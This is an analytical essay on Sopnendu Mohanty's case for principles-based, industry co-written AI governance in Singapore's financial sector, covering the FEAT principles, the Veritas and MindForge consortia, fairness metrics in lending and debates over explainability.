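# Sopnendu Mohanty's case for principles-based AI governance in finance, built with industry

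## Who Sopnendu Mohanty is and what principles-based regulation means

Sopnendu Mohanty was the first Chief FinTech Officer of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator. He thinks regulators should govern artificial intelligence (AI) in finance through broad principles, fitted to the setting in which a firm uses it. He also thinks regulators and firms should work out together how to apply those principles, and he trusts financial institutions to use AI responsibly. He has made few statements on the subject, and most are short. He made most of them in 2025, after leaving MAS to run the Global Finance & Technology Network (GFTN), which MAS set up to promote financial technology.

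### From Citibank to the regulator

Mohanty came to regulation from banking. Just before MAS hired him in 2015, he was running Citibank's network of consumer innovation labs, according to WatersTechnology's *Singapore's MAS Appoints Former Citi Head To Lead New Fintech Group*. That article says he spent 12 years at the bank, while his official biography, GFTN's *Sopnendu Mohanty*, says he spent nearly two decades at Citigroup.

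MAS put him in charge of a new FinTech & Innovation Group on 1 August 2015. finews.asia's *Singapore MAS Sets Up New FinTech And Innovation Group* reported at the time that the group was responsible for both regulatory policy and development strategy, so the officials who made policy for new financial technology also had to encourage its use. That double role probably explains much about his later views. In an interview published by the Japanese banking group SMBC Group (2025), he said his time at a regulator had left him "painfully aware" of how hard it is to encourage innovation and protect users at once.

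People don't usually credit Mohanty with work on AI governance. GFTN's biography names PayNow, Singapore's instant payment system, and the Singapore FinTech Festival, a very large annual conference. Blockhead's *Ex-MAS Fintech Chief Sopnendu Mohanty Takes Helm at GFTN* (2025) lists more achievements, including several data and trade platforms, but none involving AI. His link to Singapore's AI work is his former job as fintech chief at MAS, the financial regulator. Slides by Li Xuchun of MAS, *Responsible AI, FEAT & Veritas*, place the regulator's AI Development Office inside its FinTech & Innovation Group. The slides present Veritas, the industry consortium that wrote methods for checking AI systems against MAS's principles.

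Mohanty left MAS at the end of January 2025 and became group chief executive of GFTN on 1 February. He continues to advise MAS on technology and innovation.

### What GFTN does and how it earns money

MAS announced GFTN on 30 October 2024 as the successor to Elevandi, a not-for-profit company it had created in 2021 to run the festival and take it abroad. Mohanty chaired Elevandi's board while he was still at MAS, according to A*STAR's *Mr Sopnendu Mohanty*. GFTN (2024), the launch announcement, lists four businesses for the new body: conferences, advice, digital platforms for small firms, and an investment fund.

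Menon (2024), in *Opening Remarks by Ravi Menon at the launch of the Global Finance*, said that authorities in developing countries would get advice on digital infrastructure and financial technology policy. Private companies would get market insights, small enterprises would get analytics and help with sustainability reporting, and start-ups would get capital and introductions to partners and buyers. Menon gave no prices or revenue figures for any of this, but said that Elevandi was already financially self-sustaining, which suggests that the conferences at least covered their costs.

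The parent body is a not-for-profit that works through two commercial subsidiaries, GFTN Services and GFTN Capital. On 12 November 2025, GFTN (2025) announced that GFTN Capital and SBI Holdings, a Japanese financial group, would launch a US$200 million fund for growth-stage fintech firms, including firms that use AI, digital assets, cybersecurity and tokenisation (recording assets as tradable digital tokens). The partners aim to raise up to that amount, according to FX News Group's *SBI Holdings, GFTN set up JV fund to invest in fintech companies*. The same month, GFTN introduced an AI research engine named ALFIN, which The Asian Banker's *GFTN launches ALFIN as industry mulls next decade of financial technology blueprint* (2025) describes as proprietary.

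GFTN gains if other countries adopt Singapore's approach, because it advises emerging markets on financial technology and holds Singapore up as a model, as Lim (2025) reported in *Banks should stop using AI to 'fire hundreds of people'*, an article for the business magazine *Fortune*. Once the fund invests, GFTN will also have a stake in companies that AI regulation directly affects. Its board has ties to MAS as well. Menon, the chairman, was managing director of MAS from 2011 to 2023, and Leong Sing Chiong, one of the two deputy chairmen at the launch, was a serving deputy managing director of MAS. So when Mohanty praises the Singaporean approach, he speaks for an organisation that the regulator founded, about something his own group helped to build.

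Mohanty held these views before he had a fund to run. *AI in SME Finance* (Jagannathan, 2025), a summary of a panel on small-business lending written for the SME Finance Forum, describes him defending the same approach while he was still a MAS official. So the view cannot have come from his commercial interest, though that interest may well affect how readily he would criticise it now.

### Principles and rules

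Principles-based regulation sets the outcomes that firms must achieve and lets firms decide how. Rules-based regulation prescribes specific duties in law, usually with penalties for breaking them.

Suppose a bank uses an AI model to decide on small unsecured loans. In one quarter, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the model approves 620 of the men and 540 of the women. The gap in approval rates, 8 percentage points, is a fairness metric, a number that compares how a model treats two groups.

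Under a rules-based regime, the law might require every lender to calculate that gap each quarter and keep it below 5 points, or pay a fine. The bank would have broken that rule, whatever the reason for the gap.

Under a principles-based regime, the law or guidance might only tell the bank not to put any group at a systematic disadvantage without justification. The bank would then have to decide which groups to compare, which metric to use, and whether an 8-point gap is too large. It might find that the women in this pool had asked for larger loans relative to their incomes, and that men and women with the same loan-to-income ratio were equally likely to be approved. It would document this for its supervisor, who could accept or reject the explanation.

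The rule is easier to check, and the bank knows in advance whether it complies. But a second bank with a 4-point gap and no good reason for it would pass. A supervisor applying the principle could catch that second bank, though the principle also lets each lender choose its own measure, and lenders have an incentive to choose one that makes their models look good. How well principles work therefore depends heavily on whether firms and supervisors share a method of measurement, and on whether supervisors have the skill and the will to challenge what firms show them.

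Principles and rules can each be binding or voluntary. A legislature could make the sentence about systematic disadvantage a binding principle by enacting it with fines attached, and a regulator could publish the 5-point limit as a suggestion. People often confuse the two distinctions when they discuss Singapore, because the principles MAS published in 2018 were both broad and voluntary.

"Principles-based" is a label for Mohanty's position. In the SMBC Group interview, he talks about "context-sensitive policies" and MAS's "cooperative regulatory framework".

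### The FEAT principles

The principles he endorses there are MAS's own. MAS published the 14 principles on 12 November 2018 under the headings of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT). They apply when firms use artificial intelligence and data analytics, which MAS calls AIDA, to make decisions about financial products and services. The table paraphrases the wording that Fintech News Singapore reproduced when they came out.

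| Heading | No. | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness: justifiability | 1 | Avoid decisions that systematically disadvantage individuals or groups, unless it can justify them |
| | 2 | Have a justification for using personal attributes as inputs |
| Fairness: accuracy and bias | 3 | Regularly review and validate data and models for accuracy and relevance, and to minimise unintentional bias |
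| | 4 | Regularly review decisions, so that models behave as designed and intended |
| Ethics | 5 | Keep its use of AI in line with its own ethical standards, values and codes of conduct |
| | 6 | Hold AI-driven decisions to at least the ethical standards that apply to human ones |
| Accountability: internal | 7 | Have the appropriate internal authority approve the use of AI in decisions |
| | 8 | Answer for models it buys in as well as models it builds |
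| | 9 | Actively make management and the board aware of its use of AI |
| Accountability: external | 10 | Give the people affected a way to enquire, appeal and ask for a review |
| | 11 | Take account, in a review, of relevant and verified extra data that the person supplies |
| Transparency | 12 | Tell people, without waiting for them to ask, that it uses AI |
| | 13 | Explain clearly, on request, what data it used about a person and how the data affected the decision |
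| | 14 | Explain clearly, on request, what consequences the decision may have for that person |

If the bank in the example turned a woman down, she could use several of these. She could ask which data counted against her (13), appeal (10) and send proof of income that the model had not used (11). If the bank had bought the model from a software company, it could not refer her to that company instead of dealing with her itself (8).

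The principles also leave a lot to the firm's discretion. The first two prohibit nothing outright. A lender may use sex or age as an input, and may disadvantage a group, if it has a justification, but the text sets no test for what counts as one. Principle 5 measures the firm against its own code, even if that code is undemanding. Principle 6 does set a minimum standard, but it is only as high as the conduct of the firm's human staff. None of the 14 principles includes a fairness metric, a numerical threshold or a deadline for answering a customer.

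The FEAT principles were also voluntary. MAS's press release, in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority of Singapore Introduces New FEAT Principles To Promote Responsible Use* (2018), calls the document "guidance to firms". The OECD policy database entry, *Principles to Promote Fairness, Ethics, Accountability and Transparency*, describes them as principles for firms "to consider". Gradient Institute, which worked on the assessment methods, calls the properties the principles set out "aspirational" in *Monetary Authority of Singapore*. A bank that ignored the rejected applicant's questions might have broken a law, but FEAT itself gave her no legal claim against it.

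Industry contributed to the text from the start. When MAS announced the project earlier in 2018, it said in a release carried by Mondo Visione that practitioners from the financial sector would "co-create" the guide. According to Fintech News Singapore, the final version drew on the views of financial institutions, industry associations, fintech firms, technology providers and academics. Its list does not mention consumer groups. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb wrote in *Meet FEAT* (2018) that these were believed to be the first guidelines of their kind from any central bank or financial regulator.

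Mohanty did not lead the drafting. David Hardoon, then MAS's Chief Data Officer, co-chaired the FEAT Committee with Hsieh Fu Hua of the firm PrimePartners.

### Where his views are on record

The earliest statements are short quotations in MAS press releases between 2020 and 2023, about Veritas and MindForge, a later MAS project on the risks of generative AI. They show what he was willing to say publicly as an official, but are poor evidence of where his own opinion might have differed from his employer's.

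Jagannathan's write-up for the SME Finance Forum is more informal, and in it Mohanty says, as a personal view, that financial institutions are capable of using AI responsibly. The write-up is an organiser's summary, not a transcript, so the wording may not be his. The event probably took place in 2024. The post went up on 27 March 2025, but it lists Mohanty as Chief FinTech Officer of MAS, a job he had left two months earlier, and a speaker from ANEXT Bank, founded in June 2022, mentions the bank's two years in operation.

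The SMBC Group interview is the best single source. It followed a forum that GFTN held in Tokyo from 3 to 6 March 2025, and in it Mohanty compares approaches to regulation and says which he supports. The passage on governance is only a few short paragraphs, though. The publisher is a bank, the other interviewee was one of its executives, and nobody pressed Mohanty on the weak points. When the interviewer asked how MAS saw the risks of generative AI, Mohanty, who had left MAS by then, gave GFTN's view of the regulator's framework.

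The safest source for Mohanty's exact wording is his keynote in Istanbul on 12 June 2025, *The Next Decade of Financial Transformation* (Mohanty, 2025), which GFTN published in full. The keynote covers tokenisation, quantum computing, climate finance and digital identity, and includes one brief passage on AI regulation that mentions the EU's AI Act and Veritas side by side.

The last two items are from *Fortune*. Lim reported on a talk on 23 July 2025 in which Mohanty urged banks to use AI to lend to people without collateral. A month later, Mohanty made the same case himself in *Why banks should leverage AI to serve more than the affluent* (2025), which includes one paragraph listing the safeguards he thinks such lending needs. Both pieces are mainly about access to credit.

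No recording or transcript has surfaced of Mohanty discussing AI governance at the Singapore FinTech Festival, which he is credited with conceiving. The festival's 2023 listing has him in sessions on digital inclusion, data sovereignty and payments, and in conversation with a banking-association director about her book. In 2024 he moderated a session with the investor Robert F. Smith, according to the festival's *SFF Agenda 2024* (2024). His 2025 speaker page lists rooms but not session titles.

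Other people with ties to MAS or GFTN spoke about AI at the festival, and their words could easily be mistaken for his. *AI risks in fintech need to be managed* (Ang, 2024) reports that Menon gave the 2024 keynote on "black box" systems and human accountability. In 2025, Axel Weber, a member of GFTN's international advisory board, demanded that AI models justify their decisions in human terms. MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, gave its address that year, *Creating the future of finance* (2025).

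## How Singapore's regulator and banks built AI assessment tools together

The FEAT principles don't include a method for checking whether a bank's AI has treated people unfairly. According to Gradient Institute's *Designing a practical approach to AI fairness*, MAS began the work that followed by asking what a bank should do if society demands that its AI be fair. On 13 November 2019, MAS announced Veritas, a consortium of financial firms and their advisers that would work with it to answer that question.

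Their process has five steps. MAS states the principles. The consortium picks a few uses of AI to start with, such as credit scoring. Small teams of members write a method for assessing each kind of system, and some members turn the methods into free, open-source software. Firms then try the method and the software on their own systems. MAS later took much the same approach to generative AI, but the main products were handbooks.

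### Who did what in Veritas

MAS (2019) listed 17 founding members of the consortium: MAS, the start-up promoter SGInnovate, the audit firm EY, and 14 banks and insurers. EY helped MAS design the framework. The plan was to begin with customer marketing, risk scoring and fraud detection. By 28 May 2020 the consortium had 25 members and had narrowed its first phase to credit scoring and customer marketing. MAS explained in *"Fairness Metrics" To Aid Responsible AI Adoption In Financial Services* (2020) that credit scoring affects most customers of financial institutions, and that firms had growing scope to use AI in marketing. It is unclear whether MAS or the members chose these two uses.

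For the second phase, Li set out a job for each kind of member. Lead members developed the use cases, and other financial institutions contributed their knowledge of the business and gave feedback. Only a few firms wrote the white papers, which advisory members reviewed. Facilitators ran the programme.

| Work | Who wrote it | What they applied it to |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness, first version | United Overseas Bank (UOB) and the AI firm Element AI | Credit scoring |
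| Fairness, first version | HSBC, IAG Firemark Labs and Gradient Institute | Customer marketing |
| Fairness, revised | Swiss Re and Accenture | Insurance underwriting |
| Ethics and accountability | UOB, AXA and Accenture | Customer marketing and insurance fraud |
| Transparency | Standard Chartered, HSBC and the software firm Truera | Credit scoring and customer marketing |
| Toolkit 1.0 (software) | Accenture and Bank of China, with support from four other banks | Automating the fairness metrics |

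Testing on real systems raised a confidentiality problem, because an assessment exposes a model's objectives, its performance and the bank's customer profiles. Gradient Institute's *Fairness assessment framework for AI systems in finance* explains that the project team therefore built its case studies on synthetic and open data, while banks in the team assessed similar systems internally. The published case studies show how the method works but don't include those banks' findings.

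David Hardoon, by then MAS's special adviser on AI, said at the launch that "MAS doesn't want to dictate" (Tan, 2019, *MAS, financial institutions form Veritas to build trust in AI*). He expected the members to agree on the components of an assessment, with a minimum threshold that could vary by firm, industry and country.

The fairness method leaves the most contested point, the definition of fairness, to the firm being assessed. The people responsible for an AI system answer 18 questions and state what they think fairness requires of it. An independent assessor then uses the evidence they supply to judge how well the system meets the fairness principles. The assessor need not come from outside the firm, since Li's slides describe the result as a self-assessment report with feedback from internal stakeholders. As supervisor, MAS can still challenge a bank.

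### Whether Veritas is "mathematical"

When MAS announced the first two use cases in May 2020, Mohanty said Veritas was the first industry-wide collaboration to offer "a mathematical way to validate" AI against fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. This was still a forecast, because two teams were only about to start on fairness metrics, and work on the other three principles would come in the next phase.

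Part of the forecast came true, because the software can calculate a gap between two groups and report whether it falls within a set limit. Gradient Institute, which helped to write the method, also thinks mathematics is essential here, because AI systems have no moral awareness by default and so designers have to give them precise objectives.

But somebody has to make ethical choices before the calculation can start. The Veritas software is now part of AI Verify, Singapore's general framework for testing AI. According to AI Verify's documentation, *aiverify-veritastool*, the user names the groups to compare and either picks from more than 30 fairness metrics or answers a few questions about priorities and lets the software pick. The user can also change the pass mark from its default of 80. Two banks with identical models and customers could therefore both use the tool correctly and reach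 opposite verdicts.

The software also covers only fairness and transparency. MAS said in 2022 that the ethics and accountability method would add quantifiable measures to firms' existing qualitative checks, but finding out whether the right manager approved a model, or whether a customer could appeal, still requires checking the bank's records. A narrower version of Mohanty's claim holds: Veritas gave banks a mathematical way to check a model against their own definition of fairness. This has some value because a bank that writes down its definition before running the test will find it harder to change it afterwards.

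### From two white papers to Toolkit 2.0

The consortium finished its first phase with two white papers and open-source code, which MAS announced on 6 January in *Veritas Initiative Addresses Implementation Challenges In The Responsible Use Of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Mohanty was more modest this time. He said the work had let the consortium examine fairness "in a more granular manner", though he also expected it to make AI significantly more trustworthy. He wanted to make Singapore a hub for responsible AI in finance.

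He returned to that ambition in July 2021, when MAS opened a contest for tools that check the fairness of banks' AI, offering S$50,000 to each of up to three winners. Banks had identified the eight problems that entrants could tackle. In the statement carried by FutureCIO's *Singapore's MAS is hunting for responsible AI solutions* (2021), Mohanty argued that public trust was vital for Singapore to become a global hub.

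In February 2022 MAS released the first version of the toolkit and five white papers from the consortium, which by then had 27 industry members. The papers contained the methods in the table, a checklist for firms to use while developing software, and case studies. Mohanty presented them as evidence that a partnership between government and industry could build trust in AI and encourage innovation.

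The consortium released Toolkit 2.0 on 26 June 2023, by which time it had 31 members. Seven financial institutions had tried fitting the Veritas method into their own governance, according to MAS's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore-Led Industry Consortium Releases Toolkit For Responsible Use* (2023). Google had also applied it to fraud detection in its Indian payments business. MAS listed general lessons, which were to keep the framework consistent across countries, match the scrutiny to the risk, and train staff. It didn't report whether any system had failed an assessment. Mohanty said the new version would let firms "effectively assess" their AI against all four FEAT headings, and that the pace of AI made robust frameworks critical.

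### MindForge and safeguards for AI agents

Veritas had focused on models that score or classify people. Generative AI, which produces text and images, poses risks that can't be measured by differences in approval rates, so MAS announced MindForge in June 2023. Rajah & Tann's *MAS Project MindForge* lists the project's first-phase participants as MAS, six banks, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Accenture and the Association of Banks in Singapore.

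MAS announced the end of that phase on 15 November 2023, as Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS partners industry to develop generative AI risk framework for financial sector* (2023) records. The group had written a risk framework covering areas such as bias, legal risk, ethics and cyber security. It had also drawn up a reference architecture, which Finextra's *Singapore develops generative AI risk framework* describes as a list of components for building generative AI systems across a company. Mohanty said in a statement carried by Finance Director Europe that the industry needed "a clear and concise framework" for using the technology responsibly, and that MindForge should also stimulate innovation. The full white paper was due in January 2024 but came out in May, according to Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook*.

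The second phase added insurers and asset managers and extended the work to all kinds of AI. MAS announced plans to include those firms when Mohanty was still there, but the handbooks came out after he left. An executive handbook appeared in November 2025, and the complete toolkit followed on 20 March 2026, the date on MAS's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026). According to Fintech News Singapore, the 24 partners MAS counted were financial institutions, and other industry partners worked alongside them. Kenneth Gay, who by then held Mohanty's old post, spoke for MAS.

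By this stage MAS had more control over the content. The detailed handbook follows the four-part structure of guidelines that MAS had already put out for consultation, and MAS said the handbook would change to reflect its supervisory expectations, as FF News' *MAS Partners Industry to Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) reported. Firms had worked out what voluntary principles meant in Veritas, but in the 2026 handbook they were explaining how to do what their supervisor would soon expect of them.

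On 3 July 2026, MAS and a group of firms published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework for AI agents that carry out financial tasks on their own (Lim, 2026, *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents*, *The Business Times*). For example, when a company's agent proposes to pay a supplier, a checkpoint verifies the agent's identity and authority and compares the payment with the firm's controls and risk limits before any money moves. It then approves the payment, rejects it, refers it to a person, or lets it through with a flag for monitoring. A tamper-evident log records the decision and the rules behind it. Fintech News Singapore names Mastercard, Visa, Ant International, Circle, OCBC and Manulife among the firms that supplied examples.

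Each firm decides whether to use SAFR. It is not regulatory guidance or a supervisory expectation, and it doesn't indicate what MAS will require later, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026). SAFR came out 17 months after Mohanty left MAS. He still advises MAS, but there is no public sign that he shaped SAFR.

### The case for writing tools with industry

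One reason to involve firms is that they know their own systems. Gradient Institute argues that no single fairness measure suits every system, so the people responsible for each one have to work out whom it affects and how. Mohanty's support for "context-sensitive policies" is consistent with this view, but he doesn't argue in any of his press statements on Veritas or MindForge that firms know their systems better than a regulator could.

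Speed is another reason, since software can be changed without a vote in parliament. piwheels' *veritastool* (2021), a public log of releases, lists 47 versions of the original Veritas software between September 2021 and April 2023, but this overstates the advantage, because 38 of them came out before the end of 2021 and most were presumably repairs to new code. Guidance took much longer. The detailed handbook came out 33 months after MindForge was announced, not much less time than the European Union took to turn its AI Act from a proposal into law. The advantage is probably greater once a first version exists, since SAFR, which builds on the MindForge toolkit, came out less than four months after it. When Mohanty mentioned the pace of AI in 2023, he gave it as a reason for firms to have good frameworks and didn't compare toolkits with legislation.

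Firms may also be more willing to use what they helped to write. This is an inference from how the project worked, and Mohanty came closest to making this argument when he praised the partnership in 2022. HSBC said it could apply what it learned from Veritas in Singapore to its other markets, and MAS worked with IBM and SAS to build the toolkit into software the two companies sell to financial firms. But there is limited evidence of actual use. In June 2023, more than three years into the project, MAS reported seven pilots and still described wider adoption as work for the coming years.

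Mostly, though, he promoted these tools as a way to get more AI into finance. In 2020 he called responsible use a prerequisite for wider adoption of AI in the industry, and hoped Veritas would speed that adoption up "in the right direction". In 2021 he tied trust to Singapore's prospects as a hub. Wider adoption is a respectable aim, but people who build an assessment to speed it up have less reason to make the assessment hard to pass.

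### The absence of customers

The main objection to this method is that firms help write the standard that others will use to judge them, while their customers have no say. Nobody seems to have made this objection publicly against Veritas, but the project's membership gives it some support. Veritas's 17 founding members included no consumer organisation. Rajah & Tann's lists for the two phases of MindForge don't include one either, although the second includes five trade associations and four technology and consulting firms. In its releases on Veritas from 2020 to 2023, MAS credits the work to banks, insurers, technology companies, consultants and one research institute. A consumer body could have been among the less active members in those years, but there is no sign that one helped write anything.

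The suppliers that took part had their own interests. Truera, which sells software for explaining AI models, helped to write the transparency method with Standard Chartered, already its customer. Truera's two representatives on the project included Standard Chartered's former chief data officer, who had also helped to draft MAS's 2018 principles, as Truera (2021) advertised at the time. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft took part in the second phase of MindForge, whose executive handbook advises banks on how to vet outside suppliers of AI. None of this proves that anyone skewed the text to suit the suppliers, which also had expertise that a regulator would want.

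Customers might have changed the result because the method leaves so much to judgement. A lender worried about bad loans might choose a different fairness metric from an applicant worried about being wrongly refused. The authors did consider customers in Gradient Institute's marketing case study, which looked at whether advertising a loan led to more defaults among at-risk groups, but they decided on customers' behalf which harms counted.

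The best reply is that the firms wrote tools, while MAS kept the power to set and enforce the standard. Since October 2026, MAS has had its own guidelines for supervisors to apply. This answers much of the worry about firms assessing their own work, although a handbook written by 24 large institutions may still shape what supervisors consider normal practice. MAS's authority does less for customers, who were not part of the consortium.

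Gradient Institute offers a remedy for that. Its method separates the question of what is fair from the question of whether the system meets the bank's stated aims, which an expert can settle. If banks published their assessments, customers, ethics panels and regulators could dispute the aims. The institute hoped that banks would start publishing them, but both the assessments and their publication were voluntary. A woman refused a loan by a bank that used Veritas would learn which definition of fairness it had applied only if the bank chose to tell her.

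## What he asks of financial AI on explainability, fairness and accountability

Mohanty thinks the most pressing use of AI in banking is lending to people on low incomes. In the July 2025 talk that Lim reported, Mohanty complained that banks were more interested in using it to "fire hundreds of people". Banks normally ask for collateral, an asset they can seize if the borrower doesn't repay, and poorer people have none to offer. He thinks AI can produce behavioural data good enough to "replace the need for collateral".

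### Behavioural data in place of collateral

Behavioural data is one kind of alternative data, which is any information other than credit history or collateral that a lender uses to judge a borrower. In his August article, Mohanty cited start-ups in Kenya, Indonesia and Brazil that make very small loans using records of phone use and merchant transactions. He put the shortfall in credit for small businesses in emerging markets at $5.2 trillion.

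The idea is plausible. A conventional lender can barely distinguish a street trader with no property or past loans from someone with no income, and two years of steady phone payments would show the difference. But collateral also lets the lender recover some of its money after a default, and gives the borrower a strong reason to avoid one. Data does neither, so a lender that gives up collateral will probably charge more or lend less, however good its predictions are, a consequence Mohanty doesn't discuss.

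Alternative data can also carry bias. Suppose a lender scores people on how regularly they top up their phones. A woman who shares a phone registered to her husband will leave almost no record, so the model will give her a lower score even though it was not given her sex. In *Supervising what you cannot inspect*, an essay on bank regulation, Juneja and Sane (2026) argue that alternative data helps lenders learn about borrowers, while AI may leave customers less able to understand why a bank made them a particular offer.

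In one paragraph of his article, Mohanty acknowledges the dangers of opaque algorithms and bias, and asks for AI that regulators can understand, rigorous bias testing, and human oversight with a way to appeal against major decisions. He doesn't say in the article whether borrowers should have to consent before a lender uses their phone records. He also doesn't explain how a bank would meet his demands, so the Veritas methods, which he promoted at MAS, are the best available guide to what he might have in mind.

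### Which gap counts as unfair

Mohanty asks for "rigorous bias testing" but doesn't say which groups a bank should compare, what it should measure, how large a gap is too large, or who should run the test.

IR Global's *Fairness principles for artificial intelligence and data analytics* sets out the Veritas fairness method in five steps. The bank describes what the system is for, examines its data and models for unintended bias, measures any disadvantage, justifies the personal attributes it uses, and reviews how it monitors the system. In *Assessing AI fairness in finance*, an account from inside the project, McCalman (2021) explains that the bank should work out whom the system could help or harm before it picks a metric, and base its measures on those effects. It should also examine risky systems more closely than minor ones, because a large bank may have hundreds of models.

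An example shows how much the procedure leaves open. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan without collateral.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 800 | 600 | |
| Of these, approved | 720 | 450 | |
| Applicants who would not repay | 200 | 400 | |
| Of these, approved | 40 | 80 | |
| Approval rate, everyone | 76% | 53% | 23 points |
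| Approval rate, good borrowers | 90% | 75% | 15 points |
| Approval rate, bad borrowers | 20% | 20% | none |

Someone speaking for group B could point to the 23-point gap. The bank could reply that fewer people in group B would repay, and that even a model approving every good borrower and nobody else would leave a 20-point gap. The 15-point gap is harder to defend, because the model refuses a quarter of the people in group B who would have repaid, but a tenth of those in group A. The bank's credit department might instead conclude that the model is too generous to group B, because about 15% of the loans to that group would go bad, against 5% of those to group A.

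Even with an agreed pass mark, the result would depend on which rates the bank compared. If the bank required the lower rate to be at least 80% of the higher one, the model would fail on overall approvals (53 is about 70% of 76) and pass on good borrowers (75 is about 83% of 90).

Closing one gap can also increase defaults. To approve 76% of group B, the bank would have to lend to at least 160 people in that group who wouldn't repay, twice as many as now. A default usually hurts the borrower as well as the bank.

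A principle against disadvantaging groups without justification doesn't determine which of these gaps counts, and under Veritas the bank chooses. McCalman compares this choice to an employer's choice between gender quotas and hiring without knowing applicants' sex. Reasonable people defend both approaches, which lead to different results.

This is the flexibility Mohanty values when he calls for "context-sensitive policies". A lender that wanted to widen access could decide that the 15-point gap matters most and look for alternative data to help it recognise the 150 good borrowers it was refusing in group B. But a lender that only wanted a clean report could choose the gap among bad borrowers and announce no difference between the groups. A supervisor who objected could not cite anything in Mohanty's statements as support.

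The Veritas software can at least make the choice better informed. According to AI Verify's *Veritas Toolkit*, it calculates how performance trades off against fairness, estimates which variables contribute most to a gap, and offers ways to reduce it. In the shared-phone case, it might well identify top-ups as the source of the gap between men and women, but only if the lender knows its applicants' sex and chooses to compare the two groups.

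A bigger practical difficulty is that a real bank couldn't fill in most of the table. It finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it wouldn't know whether the 240 people it refused in group A or the 470 in group B would have repaid. It could measure the 23-point gap exactly but would have to estimate the 15-point one. Juneja and Sane suggest checking credit-bureau records to see whether refused applicants borrowed elsewhere and whether they repaid. That would work worst for the people Mohanty wants to reach, many of whom have no such records. Juneja and Sane also suggest submitting pairs of applications that differ only in a detail hinting at race or sex. This is harder with behavioural data, because the hint may be spread across months of phone use.

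### Whether regulators can understand the models

Mohanty wrote that AI must be "transparent and understandable to regulators" to promote inclusion. In his earlier interview with SMBC Group, he warned that generative AI's complexity could make decisions opaque, particularly in credit rating.

He mentions regulators here but not borrowers, who need a different explanation. A supervisor wants to know how a model behaves across all applicants, while a refused applicant wants to know why it refused her. Under MAS's own principles, firms should explain decisions to customers like her on request. *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), points out that most existing requirements don't distinguish between such audiences.

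The Veritas transparency method first helps a bank decide whether, and how fully, it needs to explain a model's predictions to its own staff and to outsiders, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS-led industry consortium publishes assessment methodologies for responsible use of AI* (2022). The software then offers several kinds of explanation. For example, it can shuffle the values of one input among the applicants and measure how much worse the model performs, which shows how much that input matters overall. It can also chart what pushed one person's score up or down. Mohanty doesn't say how much of this a regulator would need to understand, or what a bank should do with an accurate model that nobody can explain well.

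It is disputed whether anyone can explain the newest models. The risk managers' association GARP (2026) published guidance calling black-box models "incompatible with regulatory accountability" because a firm must be able to say why it declined a customer.

The usual answer is to keep the complex model and explain it afterwards. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write that these explanations may not match what the model actually did, can change greatly after a small change in the input, and can look convincing even when they are misleading. Large language models are even harder to explain, because they have billions of parameters and can answer the same question differently each time. Many firms also rent their AI from suppliers who won't explain how they trained it. In a 2024 British survey that the paper cites, half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used because it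 came from third parties.

Lenders that hope to have a language model write the explanations may find that it gets them wrong. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built such a system on a public set of 32,581 loan applications. They used two standard techniques to identify what drove each prediction, then gave the top four factors to a language model and asked it to explain the prediction briefly. In the one case they audited, it said three of the four factors had raised the applicant's risk when they had lowered it. The model was very small, and a current one would probably do better. But the two techniques had already disagreed about the order of the factors, though they mostly agreed on which ones mattered, so a bank could give a customer a different main reason depending on which technique it used.

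*LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) offers more hopeful evidence. Underwriters and prospective customers found a specially trained language model's explanations clearer than those of one without that training, and they preferred and trusted them more. That helps with communication, although people can also trust a fluent explanation that is wrong.

Juneja and Sane think regulators should require AI systems whose effects people can observe, trace to a cause and reverse, instead of asking for more explanation. A bank would log every decision with the version of the model that made it, try each update on a few cases first, and keep the previous version ready to take over. Supervisors used to inspect a scorecard, a short list of weighted factors that stayed the same for years. Banks now rent models that change continually and behave probabilistically, so supervisors have no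 fixed object to inspect. Juneja and Sane argue that if regulators respond by demanding more documentation, banks will pick the models that are easiest to document or put off using AI.

American regulators have avoided the question for now. Their April 2026 model-risk guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving", according to the OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026).

Juneja and Sane's argument is strongest for general-purpose models that a bank rents. It is weaker for credit scoring, where a lender can still build its own smaller model and leave it unchanged between reviews. Their remedy also works less well there, because a bank can correct its model in a day but can't undo the harm to a trader who missed a season because she couldn't get a loan. As a compromise, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that regulators could ask for inherently explainable models in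 critical decisions, but allow a more complex one if it performs clearly better, is only slightly less explainable than required, and comes with extra testing and human oversight.

So Mohanty's demand is realistic for the lending he cares most about, though meeting it might reduce accuracy. For the rest of finance, it depends on what he means by "understandable". If regulators must be able to follow how a model reaches its output, much of the generative AI he welcomes wouldn't qualify. Juneja and Sane's proposal would largely meet the demand if regulators only need to see how a model affects customers and trace the causes. He hasn't said which he means, though the looser meaning fits better with his enthusiasm for new AI.

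### Who answers for a refusal

Mohanty's third demand is that institutions answer for their AI, with "built-in human oversight" and "clear channels for appealing major decisions". MAS's 2018 principles already include appeals. His demand for oversight goes a little further, because none of those principles calls for a person to oversee individual decisions. The Veritas accountability method helps a bank assess its own practices, but a good result doesn't give customers anyone to complain to.

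He doesn't say who should hear an appeal, how quickly, or whether that person could overrule the model. The word "major" is a particular problem for the loans he has in mind, because a bank may consider refusing a very small loan trivial when the trader who asked for it does not.

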